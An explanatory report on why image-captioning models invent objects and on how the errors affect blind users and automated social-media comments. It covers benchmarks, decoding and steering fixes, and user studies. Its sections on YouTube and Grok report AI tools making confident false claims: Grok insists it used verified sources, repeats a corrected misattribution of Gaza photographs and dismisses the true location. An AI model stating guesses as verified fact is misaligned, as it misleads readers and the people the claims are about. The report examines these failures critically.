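People write captions for readers who know the occasion, so they may mention things the photograph doesn't show. For example, a parent may post a photograph of an empty beach with the words "ice cream with the kids after this". Training on that pair makes a model more likely to mention ice cream and kids when it captions pictures of empty beaches, because the training objective treats every word of the caption as correct.

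Oh and Hwang used their noun-by-noun score to filter the data for a model's alignment pretraining, the stage that fits the image vectors to the language model, and the model's POPE accuracy improved by 4.9%. This is direct evidence that the choice of training captions matters, though the filter may also have changed the mix of subjects, and the result concerns yes-or-no questions. Developers can also have another model rewrite the captions, as Qwen3-VL's developers did. This can remove absent objects such as the ice cream, but the rewriting model can also add details it invents.

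### Scores that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing encourage models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $k$ points, and that the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected score for answering is

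$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, only above 75%.

Their argument is about language models in general, and captions differ from exam questions because a model can leave an object out without admitting doubt. The closest test with captions is a 2018 comparison by Rohrbach and colleagues, in which training for a high CIDEr score increased errors in three of five systems. Naming a likely object will probably raise such a score. Errors did not rise in the other two systems, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

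### How DO-Bench tells causes apart

A wrong answer to "Is there a cup?" does not show why the model made the mistake. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks ten related questions about each of 124 scenes and varies the picture and the text separately. Each scene was made with an image generator and contains an object that is unusual there. It also lacks an expected object, which was removed with editing software.

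Eight of the ten questions use the whole picture, four about each of the two objects. One of the four is neutral, and the other three include a misleading hint. For the unusual object, the hint is "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that it is not in the image. The remaining two questions ask neutrally about the unusual object in closer crops of the scene. If a model misses the object in the whole scene but finds it in a crop, it had trouble perceiving the object. If it answers the neutral question correctly but follows the misleading hint, the error came from the text.

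DO-Bench turns the answers into two scores. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the average percentage of misses in the two crops. PriorRobust uses the error rates $e_0$ to $e_3$, from the neutral question to the strongest hint, and averages them with half weight at the ends:

$$A = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}e_0 + e_1 + e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_3}{3} \qquad \text{PriorRobust} = 100 - \frac{A_{\text{present}} + A_{\text{absent}}}{2}$$

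Error rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, for example, give $A$ = 31.7%.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP, from 2023, matched GPT-5.2 on the crops but scored far lower for resisting hints. Some of its success on the crops may come from a tendency to answer "yes", which is always correct there. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100 for perception and 50 for robustness. The two oldest models scored well below 50 for robustness, so the hints or the look of the scene must often have led them to the wrong answer.

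The two influences also seem to work fairly independently. Wang and colleagues tested every combination of hint and crop on four sizes of InternVL2.5. Closer crops reduced misses at every hint strength, and stronger hints increased them at every crop. Better vision alone would therefore not stop a model from following misleading text.

PriorRobust has two weaknesses as a measure of the language prior. First, it includes errors on the neutral question, so a model that misreads images scores lower even if the hints have no effect. Second, the hints are claims in the prompt, whereas the language prior comes from training. A model that accepts a hint worded "I am certain" may be deferring to the user. The scores are still relevant to alt text, because software may send a model a picture together with a headline or post that describes something else.

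### Subtracting what a blurred picture suggests

Visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, tries to cancel the language prior while the model writes. At each step, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy. Words that score well even with the noisy copy presumably owe their scores to expectation. The method then combines the two scores for each word $w$:

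$$s(w) = (1+\alpha)\, s_{\text{real}}(w) - \alpha\, s_{\text{distorted}}(w)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a table and no fork. With $\alpha = 1$:

| Next word | Real image | Distorted image | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fork" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 |
| "cup" | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.8 − 1.0 = 4.6 |

If "fork" and "cup" were the only two words, "fork" would have a probability of 55% before the correction, and "cup" would have 83% afterwards. The correction raises the probability of "cup" because the distortion lowers the score for "cup" by 1.8 but doesn't change the score for "fork".

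The formula doesn't guarantee that noise will lower the true word's score more than a false word's. If the model had mistaken a vase for a cup, the noise would also lower the score for "cup", and the method would strengthen the mistake. The method therefore can't correct a misreading of the image, though it can remove words that don't depend on the image.

The subtraction can also favor words that make no sense. A word that scores 0.0 with the real image and −5.0 with the distorted one gets a combined score of 5.0, which is higher than the score for "cup". VCD and similar methods therefore keep only words whose probability with the real image is at least a set fraction of the top word's. With a fraction of 0.1, the filter removes this word because it is only 5% as probable as "fork".

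Other versions change what the model subtracts. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative image vectors. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) also lists M3ID, which compares against predictions from language alone, and DeGF, which uses a generated image.

Recent work raises serious doubts about whether the subtraction is what helps. Bendre and colleagues examined VCD, ICD and SID by ranking LLaVA-1.5's "yes" answers by how strongly each method pushed against them. With VCD, wrong answers were hardly more likely than right ones to rank high (an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). ICD reached 0.64 and SID 0.69, but SID on average pushed the model further towards "yes" even when the object was absent. In captions, these methods strengthened invented objects as often as they weakened them. Replacing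 the subtraction with random noise of similar size worked at least as well.

Most of the gain in captioning came from the filter. By removing unlikely words, it makes random sampling behave much like greedy decoding, which already makes fewer errors. This helps explain why published results for VCD disagree. In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared VCD with greedy decoding. With VCD, LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.1%. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.4% to 48.4% for LLaVA-1.5 but rose from 46.2% to 56.6% for InstructBLIP.

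Chen and colleagues report more mixed results. In their yes-or-no test, SID was slightly more accurate than AvisC, another contrastive method (84.7% against 84.5%), but it produced more yes answers for present and absent objects alike. AvisC made a small but real improvement on the uncorrected model, recognising more present objects (76.0% against 74.4%) and wrongly accepting fewer absent ones (7.0% against 8.1%).

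Their benchmark, CONCOR, avoids such biases by directly comparing the score changes for real and absent objects. In the table above, the change is 1.8 for "cup" and 0 for "fork", so the correction favours the right word by 1.8. Across 2,000 photographs, some methods consistently favoured the real objects, while others made large corrections that were often wrong. A higher $\alpha$ helped some methods and harmed others, so strengthening the correction does not reliably improve captions.

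### Training on corrected captions

Preference training can change the model itself. To reduce hallucinations, a person or a stronger model corrects a caption, and developers train the model to prefer the corrected version over the original. A pair for the café photograph might differ only in whether the women have "two cups of coffee" or "a folded apron" between them. Because the rest of the caption is the same, the model learns mainly about the false detail rather than about style.

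In direct preference optimisation, training raises the following quantity, in which $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy from before the training, $y_w$ is the corrected caption and $y_l$ the faulty one:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

The value starts at zero. If the corrected caption becomes twice as probable as before and the faulty caption becomes half as probable, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.39. The number $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

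Preference training may teach the model to write short captions if the correctors delete every doubtful object, or to invent objects if they prefer rich descriptions. Sun and colleagues say that such training can reduce hallucinations effectively, but that collecting the feedback and training on it is often expensive. After training, each caption takes no extra time. The 2026 papers on steering and editing below compare their methods with others that need no further training of the captioning model, so they don't show whether preference training would do better.

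### Steering the model's internal vectors

Steering changes the vectors inside a model while it runs, without changing the model's weights. *CAST* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that LLaVA-1.5 gives the image more attention when asked for a caption than when asked another kind of question. This was true of 66% of the model's attention heads, the units in each layer that set how much attention each vector gets.

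CAST records each head's output for 1,000 questions and for matching caption requests, and averages the difference. It then picks the heads whose outputs best distinguish the two kinds of request, typically 100 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024. While the model answers a user, CAST adds the stored difference $S$ to the output $O$ of each chosen head:

$$O' = O + \alpha S$$

On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%. Recall rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%, so the captions did not improve by leaving things out. Time per token rose from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds, while VCD took 96.8 because it runs the model twice.

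Li and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger attention to the image. The results from HaloProbe make that doubtful, since models don't lack attention to the image when they invent objects. The added vector may also change other things, so it could work even if that explanation is wrong. Li and colleagues report that the share of faulty captions from Qwen-VL-Chat fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, but this means little for long descriptions because that model's captions averaged about five words.

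Too much steering can harm other abilities. Some methods delete the directions in the model's vectors that go with hallucination, but true descriptions use these directions too. ResOT, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, shifts the values instead. It uses 5,000 images, each with one true and one false description, to learn how the vectors are distributed in both cases. In a single direction, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the shift is

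$$z' = \mu_{\text{true}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{false}}}\,(z - \mu_{\text{false}})$$

If a value has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in false descriptions, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in true ones, the full shift changes a 6 to 1 + ½ × (6 − 4) = 2. Deletion would make it 0. ResOT applies only part of the shift when the current vector already resembles those for true descriptions.

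With ResOT, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.4% to 29.2%. InstructBLIP improved much less, from 46.2% to 39.8%. In ratings by GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5's captions rose in accuracy from 5.72 to 6.77 but fell in detail from 6.09 to 5.81. The two other models lost no detail. LLaVA-1.5 also generated text about 19% more slowly. All three models are old and have language components of 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well ResOT would work on a current model.

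### Finding the wrong words and removing them

HaloProbe leaves the writing process alone and checks the result. A small network estimates from the captioning model's internal signals whether each object is real. It trains on data balanced so that position and repetition give nothing away. A second network estimates the same thing from position and repetition only. If $f$ and $g$ are their estimates of the probability that the object is real, the combined estimate is

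$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals point slightly towards an invented object, with $f = 0.4$. For an object early in the caption, where 95% of mentions are right, the combined probability that the mention is right is 93%. For one near the end, where only 60% are right, it is 50%. HaloProbe marks the objects it classifies as invented, and GPT-5 then edits the caption to remove them.

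Zohrabi and colleagues tested this on two newer models and some older ones. The table gives results for greedy decoding on 500 COCO photographs. $F_1$ combines precision and recall for the objects named.

| Model | Captions with an absent object | Wrong mentions | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% → 17.6% | 15.2% → 5.2% | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 4.3% | 74.6 → 74.6 |
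| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% → 16.6% | 8.7% → 5.1% | 74.5 → 75.7 |

The method cut the share of faulty captions by two thirds on LLaVA-1.5 and by about half on the newer models. Of these remedies, it has the best evidence that its gains carry over to newer models, although those models started with fewer errors and so gained less in percentage points. The edited captions from Qwen3-VL probably leave out a few real objects too, because removing wrong mentions must have raised precision, and $F_1$ could only have stayed level if recall fell.

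A version without GPT-5 has the captioning model write five possible continuations of 20 tokens, keeps the one that HaloProbe rates best, and repeats. It reduced the share of faulty captions from 25.8% to 15.6% for Qwen3-VL and from 34.6% to 15.0% for InternVL3.5, with slightly higher $F_1$ for both. It needs extra computing, which grows with the number of continuations.

The gains on newer models may be smaller in practice than in this test. CHAIR supplied HaloProbe's training labels and also scored the results. Hsu and colleagues found that many of CHAIR's flags for newer models are false alarms on phrases such as "no cars are visible". A detector trained on those flags could learn to delete such phrases, and each deletion would improve its score. The training and test photographs also came from the same dataset, COCO, so the results don't show how well the detector works on screenshots,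 posters or other unfamiliar pictures.

Steering and HaloProbe also require access to the model's internal vectors, which customers of commercial captioning services usually don't have. Customers can still choose greedy decoding if the service allows it, or ask the model separately about each object in a finished caption. On LLaVA-1.5, asking one extra question per object would have caught some errors, but it would have missed every invented object for which the answer was still yes.

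## How well do AI descriptions serve blind users?

If a caption for the café photograph mentions "two cups of coffee" that aren't there, CHAIR counts one error, whether or not the reader can see the photograph. A sighted reader can see that there are no cups and will probably forget the mistake at once, but a blind reader has no reason to doubt the caption and may mention the cups in a reply to the owner.

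How serious an error is also depends on what the description is for, but blind readers often can't tell which descriptions contain errors. Checking them all would use up most of the time the software saves. The usual tools for explaining AI output don't help much either. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, point out that earlier research mostly studied sighted users and produced explanations that depend on vision. A heat map laid over the photograph, for example, is no use to someone who can't see it.

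### Explaining away a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind people, two of them with minimal light perception, read 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that some captions would be wrong, and some captions opened with a phrase such as "I am not really confident".

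The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. One tweet from Hillary Clinton answered people who say that "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by deciding that the skateboarder must be an older man. The participant had said she only half trusted the captions and asked her daughter about pictures before sharing them, yet she would probably have shared this one as a photo of a skateboarder. Another tweet linked to an article about Italy's treatment of gay people. Its caption wrongly described a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant supposed that the tennis player might be gay.

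These guesses were sensible, because pictures on social media are often only loosely related to the text. A mismatch between a caption and its context is one of the few clues a blind reader has that the caption is wrong, but these guesses show why readers may miss the error even then.

In a second study, with 100 blind or visually impaired people online, MacLeod and colleagues varied how captions expressed confidence. People were more likely to blame the caption for a mismatch when the wording stressed the chance of error than when it stressed the chance of being right. "98% sure" and "a 2% chance of being wrong" mean the same thing, but the second invites more doubt. This is a reason to keep hedges in captions, even though CHAIR often counts them as errors.

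A study of six people can show that readers explain errors away, but not how often they do it. Captioning models have also improved a lot since then and make fewer absurd mistakes, but the plausible mistakes that remain should be even easier to explain away.

### Daily use and reported harm

Blind users welcomed automatic descriptions long before the current models. In *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), Facebook's researchers report that people who tried their system in the lab reacted positively and had a better experience with photos on the site. Without the system, photos often had no description, because the people who post them frequently leave out alt text.

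Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed answers to a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey from 622 people who use AI to describe images or read text aloud. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, and the rest were sighted, with or without other disabilities. Among the blind and low-vision users, 51% used such descriptions every day. For reading text, 93% used them, and about three quarters used them for photographs, for scenes, or for details such as what a can contains.

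Most of the 622 users were fairly satisfied with the accuracy, with 8% calling the descriptions extremely accurate and 57% mostly accurate. Among disabled users, 68% chose one of those two answers, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. Disabled users may value the descriptions more because they have fewer alternatives, but those who can't see the pictures will also miss some of the errors, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

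Ninety people said that a mistake in a description had hurt them, including 21% of blind and low-vision users (61 people) and 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users are less able to check descriptions and more often use them for financial or medical information. Blind users also use descriptions much more often (only 9% of sighted users did so daily), so the figures don't show that each use is riskier for them. The percentages are of people, not descriptions, and include only mistakes that people found out about.

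One respondent used AI to fill in tax forms that a screen reader couldn't handle, and a human check then caught errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes. Another asked AI for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That answer was obviously wrong, but the respondent might never have noticed a wrong number of applications per day. In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind published the predictions of 32 experts, who had warned that AI image descriptions could contain mistakes that users wouldn't notice.

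Privacy can be an advantage of AI over a human reader. For sensitive documents, 60% of the users in the survey would choose AI if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the images went to a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users would still choose it.

### Accurate answers that don't help

Since 2015, the app Be My Eyes has connected blind people with sighted volunteers through the phone's camera. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which describes photographs and answers questions about them without a volunteer. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 blind people used Be My AI. In a University of Maryland lab, the participants practised ways of steering its replies. They then used it for ten days in their own lives and discussed the results in interviews. The study collected 418 interactions, 55 in the lab and 363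 outside it.

Participants judged about four fifths of the interactions outside the lab to be successful. One woman learned what was outside her aeroplane window, including another plane parked beside hers. Another woman found the ranch dressing in her refrigerator, but it took ten rounds of questions and answers.

The replies were long, however. Outside the lab, participants entered a median of 10 words per interaction and the app produced a median of 160. In the lab, the medians were 20 and 242. At 200 words a minute, 160 words take 48 seconds to hear, though users can set their screen readers to a faster speed. Part of the problem was that the app described the whole photograph before the user could ask anything. More than half of the participants considered this a serious limitation. One of them, who was looking for her keys, first had to listen to a description of everything else in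 the room.

Some replies were accurate but hard to act on. Be My AI tended to give positions such as "top left of the image", while participants wanted to know where something was in relation to their hand or a familiar object. In a University of Maryland article, Robinson (2026) describes a man who photographed his sausages about four times to find out whether they were brown. He told the researchers he would have preferred advice to stir the sausages and cook them for about five more minutes.

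The most useful answer also depended on the situation. Participants wanted plenty of detail in an unfamiliar room, but only what mattered for the task when they were in a hurry. A man getting ready to go out needed to know only that his clothes had no stain. A woman searching for her television remote wished the app would say when the remote was not in the picture, so she could move on to the next photograph.

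Some participants got better answers by stating their goal or by breaking a task into small questions. One woman asked separately about the surface, size and air bubbles of her bread dough. Another time, she told the app that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, and it described where nearby objects were relative to the one she wanted. These methods take effort, and participants used them somewhat less often when they were in a hurry.

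The success rate is limited evidence because it relies on the judgement of participants, who couldn't always check the app's answers. A few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs. Participants also chose which interactions to submit, and most took place in familiar surroundings with no time pressure. Success also varied between people, with five of the 11 accounting for all 53 of the shorter failed interactions. The app may therefore work less well in unfamiliar places or for people who have more trouble taking photographs.

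### Following instructions by touch

An error matters more when someone has to act on it immediately. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) gave seven blind people four household products with the manufacturers' manuals, two to assemble and two to set and troubleshoot. Participants used the AI tools they normally relied on, mainly Be My AI and the similar app Seeing AI, and sometimes ChatGPT. The time limits were about four times what sighted people had needed. Participants could ask the experimenter for help with a step, but that step then didn't count as their own.

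Only one of the 28 attempts succeeded, when a former carpenter assembled the ring light in 10 of the 12 minutes allowed. The table shows the average share of steps that participants completed correctly without help.

| Product | Manual | Steps completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ring light | Web page with one action per step | 48% |
| Desk organiser | One printed page that relied on diagrams | 11% |
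| Lamp timer | PDF in two columns and two languages | 11% for setting it, 0% for fixing it |
| Alarm clock | Fold-out sheet with six columns and three languages | 0% for both |

The scoring was strict, because every step after a mistake counted as wrong. Still, participants did much better with the ring light than with the rest. Its parts were easy to tell apart by touch, and participants could read its manual with their screen readers, so their results depended less on how well an AI tool read a page.

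The researchers reported hallucinations in 64% of the AI responses, but they used the word broadly. Some responses contained object hallucinations, naming a control that didn't exist, such as an AM/PM slider on the alarm clock. Others gave steps in the wrong order or answered a question about panels A and D with instructions for panel F. The 64% is also a share of whole responses, so it can't be compared with the share of object mentions that are wrong in ordinary captions.

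Padma Reddy and colleagues also interviewed 15 blind people about their experiences at home. One woman said an AI tool had told her to press a button that wasn't there. She kept running her hands over the surface, convinced that she had missed it, before she began to doubt the instructions.

Many of the AI responses in the tests would have been hard to use even if correct. When participants asked for directions they could follow by touch, about 80% of the responses still relied on colours, printed labels or figures. When participants asked the experimenter instead, she described the parts by feel, gave one action at a time and explained how to recognise that it had worked. They sought nearly 80% fewer clarifications from her than from the AI tools. The experimenter could see the product and knew the solution, so this shows how much good instructions help but not whether a model could write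 them.

The study covered only seven people and four products, too few to give a precise failure rate. Nobody tried the tasks without AI, so the study also can't show whether the tools helped or hindered overall. Be My AI ran on GPT-4 during the tests in June and July 2025. Later models may well make fewer of these errors, so the 64% may be out of date.

### Photographs that miss the subject

Even a better model can't read a label that the photograph cuts off. VizWiz began in 2010 as a service in which sighted people answered blind people's questions about their photographs, and it gave researchers an early collection of such pictures. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues report that 5.5% of the questions in their own study were unanswerable, compared with 7% in a sample of 495 VizWiz questions.

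The first photograph failed more often than the small difference suggests. In about 16% of Be My AI interactions, it lacked the information needed to answer the question. About two thirds of these questions (10.4% of all interactions) became answerable only after the participant sent more pictures. VizWiz users had only one picture and one question, so the two rates of unanswerable questions don't measure quite the same thing.

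Bottles and cans were especially difficult because their labels curve away from the camera. One participant tried many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture, but still couldn't get a clear one. Another took three photographs of a razor's packaging without capturing the instructions. Be My AI usually gave general advice, such as improving the light or holding the camera steady, when the problem was poor focus or an object partly outside the frame. In the assembly tests, the apps sometimes reported that an image was cut off but didn't say which way to move the phone. Participants in both the Maryland study and the American Foundation for the Blind's survey asked for directions such as "tilt left".

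If the picture can't be improved, the software should tell the user that it can't answer reliably. Anders Søgaard, whose team tested models on images and videos with too little information for a reliable answer, argues in ScienceNews' *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that this matters at least as much in an assistive tool as answering correctly. Models sometimes describe an image they never received, so they can easily make a confident guess about a blurred label too.

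### How users check a description

The quickest check is to compare an answer with what the user already knows. A participant in the Maryland study asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad, heard "February 2024" and knew that it couldn't be that old. This works for absurd answers but is much weaker against errors produced by a language prior, because people would expect those answers too.

Of the 15 people Padma Reddy and colleagues interviewed, 12 switched to another app when the first set of instructions was incomplete or confusing, so an answer that sounded complete could go unchecked. Only two routinely photographed the same page with several apps and acted when the results agreed. Sometimes the results still differed, and some people gave up on the task.

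Agreement between apps is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two apps each misread a label 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. If both use the same model on the same blurred picture, they could both be wrong nearly 10% of the time, with the same wrong answer. Be My AI, for instance, ran on a model from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. In the assembly tests, the two participants who combined several tools did no better than the others, though two people are too few to support a conclusion.

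Asking the same app again has a similar weakness. One participant repeated questions about colours, especially black, grey and navy, to see whether the answer stayed the same. But a model can be consistently wrong, as the tests with five-legged animals showed. A hint in the question can also change its answer. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The new price was right, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the app had checked the image or merely repeated his suggestion. A neutral question, such as "What is the price?", would have been a better test.

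A new photograph gives the model new information, so it helps more when the first one was blurred or badly framed than when the model doesn't recognise the object or misunderstands the layout of a control panel. The user also has to judge without sight whether the second picture is better. Photographing pages and struggling with their layout took roughly 10% to 15% of the time in the assembly tests.

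Touch is a strong check where it applies because it doesn't depend on the software. Participants reached for objects that the app had located, and one used her cane to confirm the way to an exit. But touch can't confirm a colour, a printed date or the state of a flat screen, and reaching into an unfamiliar space can be unsafe. It is also better at confirming that something is present than that it is absent, because someone who finds nothing may keep searching. In the assembly tests, for example, one AI response said that the arrow on the lamp timer was raised when it was only printed.

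A sighted helper can usually settle the question, but not always quickly. Volunteers on Be My Eyes sometimes gave directions like "press that one", which don't help a person who can't see where the volunteer is looking. Several people ended such calls and tried again with someone else. Some users found Aira, which uses trained agents, slightly better, but it requires a subscription after the first few minutes. Asking a relative can be a burden on both people, and having any helper read a bank statement or medical letter means sharing private information.

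Participants in the Maryland study therefore mostly saved human help for their most important questions. One woman relied on Be My AI for food and clothing but asked a sighted person about medication.

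## Where do automated comments go wrong?

An automated comment usually appears under a person's name, and its readers may not know that software drafted it. If the comment is false or tactless, they will blame that person. Someone who asks an app to describe a photograph, by contrast, knows that software wrote the description.

Commenting tools already in use on social media get facts wrong and use the wrong tone, as in a public library's comment that said "OMG bestie" to the owner of a closing café. Some of their false statements are about the person commenting, so nobody could catch them by looking at the picture.

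### Comments suggested from a photograph

In March 2025, Jonah Manzano, who looks for unreleased features in social media apps, posted a video of Instagram testing AI-suggested comments. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Will Suggest Comments for Users to Post About Your Photos* reports that when a user tapped a pencil icon beside the comment box, Meta AI analysed the photograph and suggested three comments. For a picture of someone smiling in a living room with a thumb up, it suggested "Cute living room setup", "Love the cozy atmosphere" and "Great photo shoot location". The website Passionfruit shows another suggestion from the test, "Gray cap is so cool".

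These comments focus on the wrong details. CHAIR would detect few errors in them because it counts only objects that are mentioned but absent from the picture. The person is presumably pleased about something, and a friend would respond to that, but the comments praise the room. "Great photo shoot location" also treats a snapshot at home as a photo shoot. Comments this general suit thousands of pictures, so they are safe, but they sound as if the commenter barely knows the person.

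Suggestions can also be too personal. A reporter for Digital Camera World describes a Facebook feed full of AI-suggested questions to ask under photos, many of them strangely personal.

Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed the test but did not say how many people had access, and the test's outcome is unclear. In a guide, ClickUp, which sells work-management software, lists suggestions in Instagram's comment box among Meta AI's features and says that access to Meta AI still varied by region, account and app version as of early 2026. This is weak evidence of the test's outcome, because ClickUp has no inside knowledge of Meta's plans and doesn't discuss the comment feature separately.

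Meta has continued with automated comments in another form. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta updates creator assistant chatbot*, reports that since November Meta's assistant for Facebook and Instagram creators has been able to pick out the most relevant questions under a post and draft replies in the creator's voice. These replies must sound like the creator, and they may also make claims about the creator's life.

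### Replies in a creator's own style

YouTube has offered a similar tool since late 2024. YouTube's earlier suggestions were short, like Gmail's "Thanks!", but the newer ones are longer and imitate the creator's style. In December 2024, 404 Media's *YouTube “Enhances” Comment Section With AI-Generated Nonsense* described the tool's suggestions to Clint Basinger, who runs the channel LazyGameReviews. They apparently drew on his earlier comments, sometimes repeating them word for word, but many were wrong or oddly intimate.

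PC Gamer's *'It’s a whole new kind of blerp'* retells several examples. Two concern a video in which Basinger tries an energy drink powder, can't find the scoop, and later shakes the container.

| What the viewer wrote | What the tool suggested in reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The scoop might be buried in the powder | "It’s not lost, they just haven’t released the scoop yet. It’s coming soon." | False claim about the product |
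| Basinger should have gripped the lid more tightly | He has a whole video on lid safety "coming soon" | Apparently invented plan |
| "Back to the blerbs", after his second channel, LGR Blerbs | "It's a whole new kind of blerp" | Garbled name |
| Delight that he was posting on the second channel | He is "a little burnt out" on very high-tech subjects | Personal disclosure |

The first two suggestions both promise something "coming soon", a phrase that YouTubers probably type often. The tool seems to have copied the phrase without any facts to support it. Google, which owns YouTube, explains on its help page *Use comment reply suggestions* that the suggestions are based on the creator's recent comments. The page doesn't mention the video itself. If the model receives no footage, nothing in its input would show that Basinger was looking for a scoop in a tub of powder, and its reply would be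 a confident claim about a scene it was never given.

The remark about burnout is a different kind of problem because only Basinger knows whether it is true. Even a model that had processed the entire video couldn't check it, and his viewers would have no reason to doubt it.

YouTube kept the feature. On a help page that was online in May 2026, the company offers it in every language that YouTube comments support and admits that "we may not always get it right". Creators can edit a suggestion and must choose to post it before it appears. This is a good safeguard for Basinger, who knows what he has planned, but a weaker one when an employee runs the channel and can't tell whether a video on lid safety is really planned.

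In June 2026, YouTube began letting channel managers group similar comments to review, answer or delete them (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering*). Grouping saves time, but a reply written for a whole group may not suit everyone in it. For example, two viewers might both mention a broken lid, one as a joke and the other because of an injury.

### Grok and the photographs from Gaza

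Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when a user tags it in a post. Unlike Basinger, the person who posted the photograph cannot reject the reply before others read it.

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely underfed nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When X users asked Grok where the photograph came from, it answered that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), an AFP article in Arab News, reports that users spread this answer and accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of disinformation. When users challenged Grok, it replied that it relied on verified sources. It eventually acknowledged the mistake, but repeated the claim about Yemen the next day.

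Grok evidently recognised a starving child, but it got the name, place and date wrong, none of which the picture showed. A model trained before the photograph was taken could not have learned from it, whereas pictures of hungry children in Yemen had circulated for years. Grok may have matched the new photograph to those older ones, although this is only a guess. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist, told AFP that nobody knows exactly why such tools give one answer rather than another. He would have expected a cautious reply listing several places where the picture could have been taken.

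Diesbach also said the chatbot relapsed because telling it that it is wrong changes neither its training data nor its alignment, by which he meant the later training that shapes what it treats as a good answer. The correction becomes part of the text in only one conversation, so the next user gets an answer without it.

Grok made similar mistakes about other photographs. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined one of a girl begging for food, which Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press had taken in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok dated it to August 2014 and placed it near Sinjar in Iraq. Dirga (2025) notes in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* that newspapers around the world had printed it on their front pages. Grok also attributed a picture in a post by the US senator Bernie Sanders to a hospital in Yemen in 2016. The picture actually showed two-year-old Yazan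 and his mother in a refugee camp in Gaza in July 2025. Many users then posted Grok's answer in reply to Sanders.

Besides getting the facts wrong, Grok stated its guesses as if they were finished fact-checks. In the case of the begging girl, it dismissed the correct location as the result of "recent misattributions". A reply beginning "This resembles photographs from" would have contained the same mistake, but readers would have had more reason to check it. Sighted users couldn't tell from the picture where it had been taken, so they were in much the same position as blind users. DW settled the question with a reverse image search, which led to the agency's own record of the date and place.

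Asking a second chatbot would not have corrected the error. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, also placed Mariam Dawwas in Yemen when AFP showed it the photograph of her, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

### Why news reports can't supply an error rate

These cases show that tools in public use make such errors, but not how often. Basinger chose which suggestions to show, the Instagram examples come from one person's demonstration, and fact-checkers look for false claims that many people have seen. News stories also rarely cover dull but acceptable replies.

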